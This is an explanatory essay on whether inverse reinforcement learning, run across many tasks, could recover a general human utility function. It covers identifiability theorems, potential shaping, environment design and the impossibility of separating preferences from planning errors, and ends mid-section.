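# Can inverse reinforcement learning, scaled up or run across many tasks, learn a general human utility function?

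## What would it mean to learn a person's utility function from behaviour?

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of inferring what someone wants from what they do. It grew out of reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a programmer defines a numerical score for good and bad results and a machine learns to maximise it by trial and error. In IRL, the researcher instead starts with a record of someone who already acts with some skill, such as driving a car or flying a helicopter, and looks for the score that would explain their behaviour.

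Engineers wanted this because good scores are hard to write by hand. Researchers in AI alignment, who try to make AI systems pursue what people want, saw a larger use for it. Nobody can write down everything a person cares about, but people act on what they care about all day. If a machine could infer a little from each action, enough inferences might add up to a general model of human utility, which it could use in situations nobody has demonstrated.

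People tend to conflate two claims about observing more behaviour, or behaviour in more kinds of situation. The first is that it lets a machine better predict what people will do, and the second is that it reveals what they value. If a commuter takes the same slow road every morning, a machine can easily predict that she will take it tomorrow without knowing why.

### A drive to work

Suppose this commuter reaches a junction each morning where she can join the motorway or stay on the back roads. Her *state* is everything about her situation that affects what happens next, such as her location, the time and the traffic. Her *actions* are the choices available to her. The *dynamics* are the probabilities that an action taken in one state leads to each possible next state. For example, the motorway might get her to work in 20 minutes four days out of five and in 60 minutes on the fifth, when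 it jams, while the back roads always take 30. States, actions and dynamics make up her *environment*. A *policy* is a rule that gives her action, or the probability of each action, in every state.

A *reward function* assigns a number to each state, or to each state and action, for how good that step is for her. Rewards add up over time, but later ones count for less. A reward *t* steps away is multiplied by γ to the power *t*, where γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. With γ at 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about 35 per cent as much as the same reward now.

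A *utility function* assigns numbers that rank whole outcomes or histories. In IRL, the utility of a history is the total reward collected along it. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, in *Provably Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, gives the example of someone in a garden. Smelling a rose brings a small positive reward and pricking a finger a small negative one, but the utility of being in the garden at that moment depends on everything still to come, and the person may be about to get married or begin a long prison sentence. Treating utility as a sum of step-by-step rewards is an assumption about people, which Russell traces to a condition economists call stationary preferences.

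The Q-value, written Q_R(s, a), links reward to choice. It is the total discounted reward the commuter can expect if she takes action *a* in state *s* and acts as well as possible from then on, with *R* as her reward function. (Discounting hardly matters over half an hour, so the sums here leave it out.) Suppose she loses one point for each minute on the road and cares about nothing else. The motorway takes 28 minutes on average, so its Q-value is −28, against −30 for the back roads, and she should take the motorway. Now suppose she also loses 30 points when a jam makes her late. The motorway's Q-value falls to −34 and that of the back roads stays at −30, so she should take the back roads.

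### The same problem run backwards

IRL infers a reward function from a policy, or from a sample of it, which reverses reinforcement learning's path from reward to policy. Russell stated the problem in 1998. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007) restates his version as determining the reward function that an agent is optimising, given measurements of its behaviour over time "in a variety of circumstances", measurements of its sensory inputs, and a model of the environment. The behaviour is usually given as *demonstrations*, which are recorded sequences of states and actions.

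The answer is rarely unique. Jordan Alexander, in The Gradient's *Learning from humans* (2018), points out that a reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal, so it fits any record at all. Ramachandran and Amir therefore gave up looking for a single answer and computed a probability for each candidate reward. For that they needed a rule for how likely an action is under a given reward, and they chose one that allows for slips:

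P(a | s, R) ∝ exp( Q_R(s, a) / temperature )

A person who follows this rule is *Boltzmann-rational*: she chooses better actions with exponentially higher probability, and the temperature sets how noisy her choices are. Near zero she almost always picks the best action, and at very high temperatures she picks almost at random. Bayes' theorem then turns the rule around:

P(R | actions) ∝ P(R) × P(a₁ | s₁, R) × P(a₂ | s₂, R) × …

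P(R) is the prior, the probability that the researcher gives to each reward before seeing any behaviour. Ramachandran and Amir suggest choosing a prior that suits the problem. For instance, if only a few states are likely to matter, the prior can favour rewards that are close to zero in most states.

Suppose the commuter is equally likely, before we observe her, to mind only the travel time or to mind both the travel time and being late. With the temperature set at 2, she takes the back roads on any one morning with probability 0.27 if she minds only the time and 0.88 if she also minds being late. Seeing her take them once raises the probability that she minds being late from 50 per cent to about 77 per cent. After five such mornings in a row, the odds that she does are roughly 377 to 1.

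That multiplication depends on two assumptions, which Ramachandran and Amir state explicitly. The first is that the person is trying to maximise her total reward, so she is not, say, exploring the roads out of curiosity. The second is that her policy does not change over time, so each morning counts as separate evidence. Later researchers have worked on loosening the first assumption. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) lists several who modelled people as uncertain or systematically suboptimal, and notes that all of them still assumed a fixed human policy.

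### Where the hope came from

Russell's 1998 proposal had modest aims. According to *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018), he had in mind computational models of human and animal behaviour, and he thought a reward function was inherently easier to transfer than a policy. A small change in the environment can make a learned policy useless, but the reward function still applies, so the machine only has to work out a new policy.

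In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Andrew Ng and Russell formalised the proposal. They characterised the whole set of rewards for which a given policy is optimal and derived three algorithms for choosing among them. They thought IRL could be used to teach a machine a skill by example and to find out what a natural system is optimising. They justified the approach by arguing that the reward function is "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task", a line that Alexander quotes. That claim is about a task, and an early success that Arora and Doshi describe was on the same scale. Researchers inferred an expert helicopter operator's preferences over 24 features of flight and used the result to teach a remote-controlled helicopter advanced manoeuvres. Roboticists still present IRL in much this way. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026)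 uses the example of a robot that has to cross a city as quickly as possible to contrast IRL with behaviour cloning, which copies the demonstrator's actions directly.

Russell extends IRL from tasks to people in his later writing and interviews. On the Future of Life Institute's *AI Alignment Podcast* (2019), he said that human behaviour, as evidence, means "everything humans do and have done in the past". Every book, film and television broadcast contains information about behaviour and therefore about preferences, and IRL is the way to extract it. In his example, someone who asks for coffee would not want the machine to empty their bank account to get it. The request is a "little local manifestation" of the person's overall preference structure, which the machine should serve.

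Russell suggested in an 80,000 Hours interview, *The flaws that make today's AI architecture unsafe and a new approach*, that machines could build a general prior about human preferences from sources such as novels, then refine it for each individual they deal with. He noted in an Edge essay that the record of human behaviour also includes people's attitudes to what others do, and that machines can pool what they learn to the extent that humans share values.

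Russell acknowledges that people's actions do not always reflect their values, because people are inconsistent, weak-willed and limited in how far ahead they can think. When two people play chess, he remarks, one of them usually loses, "but not on purpose". He expects machines to need much better cognitive models of humans before they can learn from such behaviour.

Russell and his colleagues proposed *assistance games*, in which the robot tries to satisfy the human's reward function without knowing what it is, rather than watching, settling on a reward and then maximising it. According to Russell's *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, the main difference from IRL is that the robot's presence affects what the human does, so the human may try to teach. The robot's uncertainty also matters, but only while it can still learn. Ramachandran and Amir proved that a machine with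 a fixed set of evidence does best, on average, by acting as if the mean of its candidate rewards were the true one, which leaves it no reason to ask or to wait. Assistance games change how the robot gets evidence and what it does in the meantime, but they still depend on human behaviour being informative about human preferences.

### How much to learn

A machine that "learns what I want" might learn a little about my preferences or a great deal. *Ambitious vs. narrow value learning*, an essay on Arbital by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, describes both ends of this range. In narrow value learning, the machine learns the subgoals a person is currently pursuing, such as getting an appointment on Tuesday without inconveniencing anyone, or fixing one bug without adding others. In ambitious value learning, it learns the person's preferences over very long-term outcomes, well enough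 to carry on with his goals if he died tomorrow or, if humanity disappeared, to rebuild the kind of civilisation people would want.

*Ambitious value learning* means learning a utility function good enough that a machine maximising it would do better than people would themselves. Christiano thinks this is very hard because the function must answer questions on which people are unsure or contradict themselves, such as how to weigh their own welfare against that of others, and questions that rarely come up in daily life, such as which kinds of creature matter. He doubts that there is a single fact about "what I want" in many of these cases, and he finds it unclear how anyone would solve the problem even with unlimited computing power.

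He also acknowledges that narrow learning might not be enough, because a sufficiently clever machine could make much better long-term plans than humans can, and people will eventually want to use them. He replies that narrow learning may achieve more than it seems to. A machine could narrowly learn people's aims, such as staying in control of their AI systems or understanding better what they want. If it served those aims well, it could leave the deepest questions to people.

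Imitation is less demanding than either. A perfect copy of someone's policy acts only as well as that person does. Much IRL research aims at imitation and uses the reward function as a tool for getting there. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas et al., 2008) describes the problem as recovering a utility function that makes a near-optimal policy "closely mimic demonstrated behavior". One exception is Syed and Schapire's 2007 work, which *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* credits with showing that a learner can sometimes outperform the human it learns from. But a good result in an imitation experiment is evidence about imitation, and using it to support ambitious value learning requires further argument.

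### More data and more tasks

Giving an IRL system more data has different effects from giving it more tasks. A *task* is one environment together with any goal specific to it. More data means more demonstrations from the same task, while more tasks means that the environment, the goal or both vary.

A third possible reward would also fit the commuter's choices. Under this one, she does not mind being late, but she gains six points for taking the back roads because they have trees along them. The back roads now score −24 and the motorway −28. The four-point gap is the same as under the lateness reward, so the two rewards imply the same probability for every choice she makes at that junction. Watching her for ten thousand more mornings would show more precisely how often she takes the back roads, but not whether she takes them to avoid being late or because she likes the trees.

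Then roadworks begin, and a speed limit makes the motorway take 27 minutes every day, with no jams. If she was worried about being late, the motorway is now better, scoring −27 against −30 for the back roads. If she likes the trees, the back roads are still better, scoring −24 against −27 for the motorway. Only the dynamics have changed, not her reward, but one morning under the new conditions is better evidence of her motive than any number of mornings under the old ones.

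With unlimited data of the same kind, a researcher would know her exact policy in one environment. With unlimited tasks as well, the researcher would know it in every environment anyone could set up. The extra tasks would add information about her reward, because some changes to it, such as replacing her dislike of being late with a liking for trees, leave her policy the same in one environment but alter it in another. Russell's 1998 definition refers to a variety of circumstances, which suggests varied tasks. His archive of books and films would supply both repeated observations and varied tasks, since it shows many people doing much the same things and some people in very unusual situations. But it mostly lacks the formula's other inputs. A novel doesn't list the actions open to each character or the probability of every outcome.

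To be general, one reward has to hold across tasks. The reward that explains the commuter's route should also fit her choice of where to live and whether she would accept less pay for a job closer to home. If each task needs its own reward, the researcher has a collection of narrow models. The reward also has to *transfer*, which means it must lead to choices that are good by her own standard in tasks that supplied no data. If the city opens a tram line, the reward should correctly predict whether she would be better off taking the tram before she has ever tried it. The hardest requirement is that the reward guide choices beyond human skill. A machine that redesigned the whole city's transport on her behalf would be choosing among plans she could not have drawn up and might not be able to judge, and none of her demonstrations would show which plan to prefer.

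It is hard to check a learned reward against a real person. Arora and Doshi review ways of scoring an IRL system, the easiest of which is to count how often the learned policy picks the same action as the person. But a policy can match almost everywhere and still fail in the one state where the choice mattered most. They favour inverse learning error, which compares the value of the person's own policy with the value of the policy derived from the learned reward, both calculated with the true reward. Ramachandran and Amir could measure their method's error in simulation because they had generated the environments themselves, with between 10 and 1,000 states, and had drawn the true rewards at random before simulating imperfect agents to act on them. The same measurement can't be made for a human commuter, because nobody knows the commuter's true reward.

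## Do many tasks remove the ambiguity that one task leaves?

The commuter's choice of road fitted two motives until roadworks changed the motorway, after which one morning's choice could tell them apart. Researchers have proved theorems about *identifiability*, which is whether unlimited data of a given kind would leave only one possible reward, ignoring differences that never affect behaviour. The theorems cover how many environments are needed, how much they must differ, and what stays hidden however many there are. Nearly all assume that the person acts optimally or Boltzmann-rationally, so they describe the best case for IRL.

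### How a wrong reward can fit perfectly

Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell described the main source of ambiguity in 1999. Take any function φ that gives a number, called a potential, to each state. Then replace the reward *r* with

r′(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ E[φ(s′)] − φ(s)

where s′ is the next state and E is the average over the places the action might lead. This is *potential shaping*. The person collects the potential of each state as she arrives and pays it back as she leaves, so the payments cancel along any route except for the potential of the state where she started, which she can't change. The Q-value of every action in state *s* shifts by the same amount, −φ(s). The gaps between actions stay the same, and so do the best action and the Boltzmann probabilities.

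Suppose someone starts at A and can go to X or Y, with no discounting (γ = 1). Going to X gives a reward of 0 and leaving X gives 10. Going to Y gives 4 and leaving Y gives 0. Let φ be 10 at X and 0 everywhere else.

| Action | True reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Go from A to X | 0 | 10 |
| Leave X | 10 | 0 |
| Go from A to Y | 4 | 4 |
| Leave Y | 0 | 0 |

In both columns, the trip through X is worth 10 and the trip through Y is worth 4, so the person should choose X. If she is Boltzmann-rational with a temperature of 2, she goes to X about 95 per cent of the time under either reward. Watching her at A therefore can't show which column is right, however many times she chooses.

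Then the path changes, and "go to X" now leads to an empty dead end. Under the true reward that action is worth 0, and she should go to Y for 4. A machine that had learned the shaped reward would still assign 10 to going towards X and would walk into the dead end. The 10 was the potential of the place where the action used to lead, so the shaped reward encodes the old dynamics.

If the person acts optimally, one demonstration in the changed environment settles this question, because she goes to Y and that rules out the shaped reward. If she is Boltzmann-rational, seeing her go to Y once favours the true reward by about 19 to 1, and seeing it twice by about 345 to 1.

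It does not rule out every shaped reward. With φ(X) at 3 instead of 10, setting out for X yields 3, which is still less than the 4 from Y, so an optimal person goes to Y just as she would under the true reward. The machine learns from her only that φ(X) is no more than 4. A Boltzmann-rational person reveals more, because she sometimes walks into the dead end by mistake. The temperature times the logarithm of her odds of choosing Y equals the gap between the two options, which is 4 − φ(X). If she goes to Y 88 per cent of the time, the gap is 4 and φ(X) must be 0. The strongest identifiability theorems therefore depend on the person making mistakes according to a known formula, because the frequency of her mistakes shows how much she prefers one option as well as which one she prefers.

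Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out exactly how much of the reward a single environment leaves undetermined. They used entropy regularisation, a close relative of the Boltzmann-rational model in which the person gets a small bonus for keeping her choices varied. She still chooses by the exponential rule, but her Q-values include future bonuses. With *n* states and *k* actions, the reward consists of *nk* numbers. Knowing the policy gives only *n*(*k* − 1) equations, because the probabilities in each state must add up to 1, so *n* numbers remain free. With 10 states and 4 actions, a researcher who knew the policy perfectly would have 30 equations for 40 unknowns.

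They also proved that, for any set of values describing how good each state is overall, exactly one reward makes the observed policy optimal with those values. The policy therefore gives no direct information about the values of states. Cao and colleagues describe the underlying difficulty as separating immediate rewards from future ones, which in the example means telling whether the 10 points come on the way to X or on leaving it.

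### When the machine chooses the tasks

Watching the same person in many environments might resolve some of the ambiguity that one environment leaves. Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017) studied this in *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* by splitting a person's reward into two parts. Her personal reward, θ*, stays the same across tasks and covers concerns such as her health, finances and moral principles. The task reward, *R*, is specific to each task and is given to the machine. In each task she maximises θ* + *R*. In their driving example, *R* rewards a car for completing a parallel park, while θ* covers unstated courtesies. A car that optimised only *R* might park perfectly but block in its neighbours.

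θ* is the part that resembles a general utility function. Amin and colleagues give it one number per state, between −1 and 1, and prove that two such rewards produce the same behaviour in every possible task only if they differ by a constant. They remove the constant by setting one reference state to zero.

When the machine can design the tasks, it can find θ* with a binary search. It builds a world where the person can either stay in each state forever or move to the reference state and stay there. It then adds a known task reward to staying. Suppose the person's own reward for some state is 0.3. With a task reward of 0 she stays, so her reward is at least 0. With −0.5 she leaves, so it is at most 0.5. With −0.25 she stays, so it is between 0.25 and 0.5. Each task halves the range, and after seven tasks the midpoint is within 0.01 of her actual reward. In general, the search takes O(log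 1/ε) tasks to reach an accuracy of ε. This doesn't depend on the number of states, because each demonstration shows what she does in all of them.

The seven-task procedure is closer to an ideal laboratory experiment than to watching someone live. The researcher must be able to put the person in any state, leave her only two options, and give her task rewards in units exactly comparable with her own reward. Economists partly achieve this when they offer people money to give things up. An earlier version of the proof works without task rewards, but the researcher has to redesign the environment instead. Nobody could run the experiment for a state like "democracy has ended", and ambitious value learning needs answers about such states.

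### When the world chooses the tasks

Amin and colleagues also considered a machine that cannot choose its tasks. It proposes a policy for each task, and if the policy is within ε of the best by the person's standard, she lets the machine go ahead. If not, she is surprised, the proposal counts as a mistake, and she demonstrates what she would have done.

Their algorithm treats each candidate reward as a point in a space with *d* dimensions, one for each feature that the reward depends on. The machine keeps an ellipsoid containing every candidate it has not ruled out and acts on the reward at the centre. When the person corrects it, her demonstration shows that θ* lies on one side of a flat cut through that centre. The machine throws away the other side and draws the smallest ellipsoid around what remains, which shrinks the volume by a factor of at least e^(1/(2(d+1))). A small region around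 θ* always survives, because she only corrects errors larger than ε. The volume can therefore shrink only so many times, and the total number of mistakes is at most

2d(d + 1) ln(4√d / ε)

With ε at 0.01, that is about 1,570 mistakes for 10 features and about 19 million for 1,000. A person who corrected the machine once a minute for eight hours a day would need more than a century to correct 19 million mistakes.

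That is an upper limit. A better algorithm might need far fewer, but not as few as seven. Amin and colleagues proved that in the worst case any algorithm makes a number of mistakes that grows at least as fast as *d* log(1/ε). In their proof, an adversary goes through the features one at a time and asks whether each is above a threshold set in the middle of its remaining possible range. The machine can only guess, so it gets about half of them wrong. Each pass through the features therefore halves the remaining uncertainty and produces about *d*/2 mistakes. For 1,000 features and the same accuracy, this argument gives a few thousand mistakes. If the person demonstrates single trajectories instead of a complete policy, the upper limit is higher, because it grows with 1/ε² rather than log(1/ε).

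The bound is on mistakes, and a machine can stop making mistakes without ever learning θ*. If the same task keeps coming up, the machine can copy the person perfectly after one demonstration, so it never surprises her again and learns nothing more about her reward. Amin and colleagues do prove that if no possible task could lead the machine into a mistake, its estimate is within ε of θ*. But the machine can't tell whether it has reached that point, because it doesn't choose the tasks. A household robot that has gone a year without surprising its owner has shown that it can predict what she wants in the situations that came up that year. It may still have learned the equivalent of the shaped reward and not yet have met a dead end that would reveal the error.

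They also studied a middle case in which the environment stays fixed and the machine can vary only the task reward. How much the machine learns depends on how varied the available outcomes are. If every action leads to the same result, the person has no reason to prefer one action over another, and the machine learns nothing, whatever task rewards it offers.

### What two environments can and cannot show

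When the machine can observe a full entropy-regularised policy in each environment, two environments are often enough. A false reward can survive both only if it differs from the true one by a potential shaping in each. There must then be potentials φ₁ and φ₂ that satisfy

φ₁(s) − γ₁ E₁[φ₁(s′)] = φ₂(s) − γ₂ E₂[φ₂(s′)]

for every state and action, where the subscripts mark the two environments. Constant potentials always satisfy this, and they are harmless. Cao and colleagues proved that if the environments allow nothing else, the two policies reveal the reward up to a constant. Two different discount factors in a single environment can do the same job. In practice that would mean observing a patient person and an impatient one who share the same reward.

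Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned this into a test that a computer can run. They put the equations for both environments into one matrix with 2|S| columns, where |S| is the number of states. The reward is identifiable up to a constant if and only if the matrix has rank 2|S| − 1, meaning that all but one of its columns are independent. This condition is easy to satisfy in simple worlds. They generated 100 random cases with 18 states and 5 actions, and all 100 passed. A grid of 100 squares also passed when the two environments differed only in how often the agent slipped to a random neighbouring square, which was 40 per cent of moves in one and 20 per cent in the other.

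However, many environments contain something that changes regardless of what the person does, such as the weather or the stock market. Rolland and colleagues proved that in this case no number of environments identifies the reward. For example, someone's umbrella shows that she dislikes getting wet, but none of her choices shows how much she enjoys sunshine for its own sake, because she gets the same weather whatever she chooses.

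This gap doesn't affect predictions of what she will do, but it is an obstacle to ambitious value learning because it matters once a machine can affect things that she can't. A machine that could change the weather for her, for example, would need to know how much she likes sunshine, and her behaviour contains no information about that.

Rolland and colleagues respond that a machine may not need the exact reward if every reward that fits the old environments also gives the right policy in the new one. They show that this happens exactly when watching the person in the new environment would reveal nothing further about her reward. They tested the idea in a grid with 400 states in which wind pushes the agent. The learner could never identify the reward, but after watching experts under four different wind patterns, it could act optimally under any other pattern, and watching further experts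 added nothing.

Their other test was an economic model of a firm deciding how much to invest while its productivity varies at random. The matrix had rank 552, short of the 799 needed, so the extra environments did not identify the reward. The learned reward still led to the right policy when they made productivity far more volatile. When they also assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of three known quantities (sales, existing capital and new investment), they recovered the weights exactly.

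This weaker goal is still useful. The economist Robert Lucas argued in 1976 that people change their decision rules when the government changes its policy, so forecasts based on their old behaviour go wrong. Cao and colleagues cite him to explain why imitation is not enough, and Rolland and colleagues give the example of a tax on financial trades, whose effects depend on what traders want. Varied environments can therefore improve prediction in new conditions even when part of the reward remains unknown.

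### How different the environments have to be

The rank test gives a yes or a no, and it assumes that the researcher knows each policy exactly. With a finite number of demonstrations, a yes can mean very little. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) shows this with a two-state world. The person gets 1 point in the good state and 0 in the bad one. In one environment, she lands in the bad state with probability 0.75 whatever she does. In the other, the probability is 0.25, except that one action in one state changes this by a small amount, β.

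The two environments pass the rank test for any β above zero. Yet a learner with limited data could easily settle on the true reward with its sign flipped, which subtracts a point for being in the good state. In the environment where her actions have no effect, the person's behaviour fits this flipped reward perfectly, as it would fit any reward. In the other, it fits almost perfectly, with an error that shrinks along with β. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour then apply the flipped reward in a third environment, where the agent's actions determine whether it stays in the good state, and the flipped reward favours leaving. They calculate a loss of about 4.81 under the true reward, which is never more than 1 point per step.

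Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour replace the yes or no with a measure of degree. In each environment, the potential shapings form a subspace of the space of all rewards. If two of these subspaces nearly line up in some direction, an error in that direction is nearly undetectable in both environments. *Principal angles* measure how closely the subspaces line up. They prove that if the angles between two environments are large enough, given the accuracy of the data, the learned reward transfers to any new dynamics within a set margin of error. With a single environment, they can guarantee transfer only to slightly changed versions of it.

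Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's later paper, *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features and proves that the squared error in the weights falls in proportion to 1/*n*, where *n* is the number of demonstrations. In earlier guarantees for IRL, the error measure typically fell only as 1/√*n*, so halving it took four times as much data rather than twice as much. The paper also proves that no method can improve on the 1/*n* rate when the dynamics are deterministic and the person fits the model.

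The theorem covers only the parts of the reward that affect behaviour in the environment where the data came from. In the dead-end example, more demonstrations at A would only make the estimate of the gap between X and Y more precise.

### Choosing environments that reveal more

If data from the right environment is so much more informative, a machine should choose where it observes people. Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis (2024) do this in *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, using mazes that contain three goals and some squares of lava. In a fixed maze, the simulated expert always heads for the nearest goal, so the learner gets no information about the other two. For each available maze, their method estimates how much less reward the learner's best current policy would get, on average, than a policy based on the true reward. The learner is then given a demonstration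 in the maze where this expected loss is largest. After three mazes chosen this way, the learner had located all three goals and most of the lava.

Their method came without a guarantee about how many demonstrations it needs, but *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) proves one for a related method. The learner first cycles through a fixed set of environments to get a rough estimate of the reward. After this warm-up, it repeatedly picks the environment where the expert's behaviour would be most sensitive to the parts of the reward that are still uncertain. The worst loss across the set then falls roughly as 1/n, where n is the number of demonstrations. This rate doesn't depend on how many environments there are, so a large set full of near-duplicates doesn't slow the learner in this phase.

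In experiments, the method matched its competitors with up to five times fewer demonstrations. In one set of 100 random mazes, a version that skipped the warm-up needed 20 demonstrations to do as well as simple cycling did with 100. This version often picked mazes in which every goal was blocked. These mazes were informative because the expert, with no goal to reach, wandered about evenly, which showed that no reachable square was worth more than another. Kleine Buening and colleagues, by contrast, had counted it as an advantage of their approach that it generally avoids unsolvable environments.

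Villin and colleagues also tested how well the learned rewards carried over to 1,000 environments that the learner had never seen. After 100 demonstrations from a varied set of 10 environments, the worst-case loss was 0.126 for active choice without the warm-up and 0.196 for cycling. With a single environment, it was 0.244 for IRL and 0.200 for behaviour cloning, so copying the expert's actions did better than learning a reward. With a more evenly varied set, behaviour cloning from a single environment again did better, at 0.151 against 0.182 for IRL. The classic argument for IRL, that a reward transfers better than a policy, held in these tests only when the reward came from several environments.

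Even the best choice of environments can leave parts of the reward undetermined. Villin and colleagues split the possible loss in a new environment into two terms. The first shrinks as demonstrations accumulate. The second comes from parts of the reward that matter in the new environment but had no effect on behaviour in any of the old ones, so more demonstrations in the old ones don't reduce it. Their experiments are also small, with at most 49 states, and use simulated experts who follow the assumed model exactly.

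### Acting while some ambiguity remains

A machine will often have to act in a new environment without further demonstrations. It could pick any reward that fits the demonstrations it has, as many IRL methods do. It could also guard against the worst reward that fits, but this tends to make it overcautious and is hard to compute. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, propose planning with the average of the rewards that fit.

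The average depends on how the researcher weights the candidate rewards. The obvious choice, equal weight for every reward between −1 and 1, is not neutral, because it makes some policies more probable than others before anyone has observed the expert. After the paper corrects for this, the average for an optimal expert is 1 for each action the expert took and 0 for the alternatives in the same state. For an entropy-regularised expert, it is the logarithm of the probability of each action.

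The machine thus gets a reward for repeating what the expert did. Lazzati and Metelli found in simulations that the resulting policy roughly replays the expert's actions in the new environment. Replaying them may be a sensible default, but it can't supply information that the demonstrations lack. In the dead-end example, the average reward is 1 for "go to X" and 0 for "go to Y", so the machine walks into the dead end again.

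Hao, van der Laan and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study how to transfer a reward from one source environment to one target. The usual approach estimates a reward first and then plans with it, so errors in the estimate carry over into the plan. They solve both problems together, which cancels the effect of small errors in one part of the reward estimate, and they confirm the benefit in a simulator of sepsis treatment. Their method needs source data that covers the situations the machine will meet in the target.

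However, to get a single reward from one environment, they have to choose a convention. One standard convention makes the rewards in each state average zero. Leaving X is the only action available at X, so this convention sets its reward to 0 and moves the 10 points back to the step of going to X. At A, the averaging then gives 3 for going to X and −3 for going to Y, so the machine takes the dead end again. A different convention would have given the right answer, but the data don't show which one to use. The statistical improvement is real, but it applies to whichever reward the convention selects.

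### What all of these results take for granted

All of these methods for combining tasks rely on the person having the same reward in every task. If her reward changes between tasks, two policies that seem to narrow down a single reward may reflect two different ones. Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, examine rewards that can change over time and note that ambiguity can then arise at every step. They get a definite answer only by adding assumptions, for instance that the reward changes as rarely as possible or that it combines a small number of features. The theorems don't establish whether human preferences are stable enough to satisfy such assumptions.

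The researcher also has to know what the reward could depend on. The bounds of Amin and colleagues and the 1/n results require a list of features, and the rank tests require a complete list of states and actions that all the environments share. If the list for the commuter covers travel time and lateness but leaves out trees, the learner will have to use something else to explain the choices she makes because she loves trees. An engineer can often write a reasonable list for a single task, but a general utility function would need one list that covers making coffee, choosing a career and voting. Longer lists also allow many more mistakes, as the jump from 1,570 to 19 million shows.

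Most of the theorems also assume known dynamics. Rolland and colleagues warn that the rank of their matrix is very sensitive to small errors in the transition probabilities, and they give a stricter test for use when those probabilities are estimated. The person must know the dynamics too, because the models assume she plans with the true probabilities.

Finally, the researcher has to know the *planner*, which is the process that turns a person's reward into actions. Rolland and colleagues acknowledge that real people do not follow their idealised model, although their results extend to a wider family of similar models. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, like Villin and colleagues, can allow for a person who departs from the model, but this adds an error that grows with the departure. Suppose the person at A is more careful on unfamiliar ground, so that her temperature drops from 2 to 1 once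 the path has changed. She would then go to Y 98 per cent of the time. A machine that still assumed a temperature of 2 would infer a gap of 8 points instead of 4, and so a dislike of the walk towards X that she doesn't have.

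## Can many tasks separate what people want from the mistakes they make?

Suppose the commuter cares only about her travel time but believes the motorway jams on 35 per cent of mornings, when it actually jams on 20 per cent. She therefore expects the motorway to take 34 minutes on average instead of 28, and she compares −34 for the motorway with −30 for the back roads. A commuter who knows the traffic and minds being late arrives at the same two numbers. The two explanations predict the same choices every morning, but a machine driving her to work should take the back roads if she minds being late and the motorway if she is misinformed.

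A different task can separate these explanations. If her employer stops caring when she arrives, a commuter who minded being late no longer has a reason to avoid the motorway, which now scores −28 against −30 for the back roads, while one who overestimates the jams stays on the back roads. But this test works only because the machine has a short list of explanations and the commuter makes the same mistake in the new task. The identifiability theorems also assume that the researcher already knows the planner, and extra tasks help much less without that knowledge.

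### A complete record of behaviour

Christiano deliberately simplifies the problem into what he calls the *easy goal inference problem*. It assumes unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. The table already covers every task anyone could set her, so observing her on more tasks would add nothing. The problem, which Christiano considers wide open, is to find any reasonable approximation to what she wants, in any reasonable format.

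A perfect copy of someone does no better than she does. To do better, the machine also needs a way to tell which of her actions to keep and which to drop, and only a model of her errors can provide that. IRL researchers have usually treated the error model as a detail, modelling people as making good choices with some random noise added, but Christiano argues that it is the main part of the problem. Standard training doesn't help either, because it favours whichever model predicts best, and the table already predicts perfectly.

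Christiano also doubts that describing how people depart from the rational pursuit of their goals would be easier than describing all of their behaviour. Human decisions come from many interacting processes shaped by evolution. If there is a principled answer to what the brain is optimising, it may well be reproductive success, which is not the goal researchers hoped to learn. Simple error models have been good enough in narrow domains where people act more or less rationally, such as driving from one place to another, but he does not expect them to work for designing a city or running a company.

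### Why every reward fits

Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) proved a formal version of this worry in *Impossibility of deducing preferences and rationality from human policy*. They model a person as a pair: a reward function and a planner. A pair is compatible with her behaviour if the planner, given the reward function, produces her actual policy. They assume that the machine knows this policy perfectly, then ask which pairs it can rule out.

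A commuter's policy alone can't rule out any reward. For any reward, there is a planner that ignores its input and always produces the policy she follows, so that reward and planner are together compatible with her behavior. The table applies this construction and some less obvious ones to a commuter who really does mind being late.

| Planner | Reward | What a machine maximising this reward would do |
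|---|---|---|
| Picks the best option | Loses points for time on the road and for being late | Take the back roads |
| Picks the worst option | Gains points for time on the road and for being late | Drive around until she is late |
| Does what she does, whatever the reward | Zero everywhere | Anything |
| Picks the highest immediate reward | One point for each action she actually takes, zero for the rest | Copy her |

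All four pairs reproduce her behaviour exactly. The last reward is the one that Lazzati and Metelli's averaging method gives for an optimal expert.

Armstrong and Mindermann also worked out how much the machine could lose by acting on its conclusions somewhere new. Suppose that, by some reward, the best plan available there scores 10 and the worst scores −10. A plan that scores 4 by this reward scores −4 by the opposite reward, which fits her behaviour equally well. If the opposite reward is the right one, that plan loses 14, because a score of 10 was possible. The safest choice is a plan that scores 0, which loses 10 under either reward. That is half of the largest possible loss, and they prove that no plan can guarantee a smaller loss.

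They compare the result to David Hume's argument that no set of facts about how things are can establish how they ought to be. A person's behaviour is a fact, but calling some of it a mistake requires a standard that the behaviour doesn't contain.

### Why simplicity doesn't help

Scientists face a version of this problem, since infinitely many theories fit any set of data, and they usually deal with it by preferring simple theories. It seems natural to do the same here, because a planner that deliberately picks the worst option sounds contrived.

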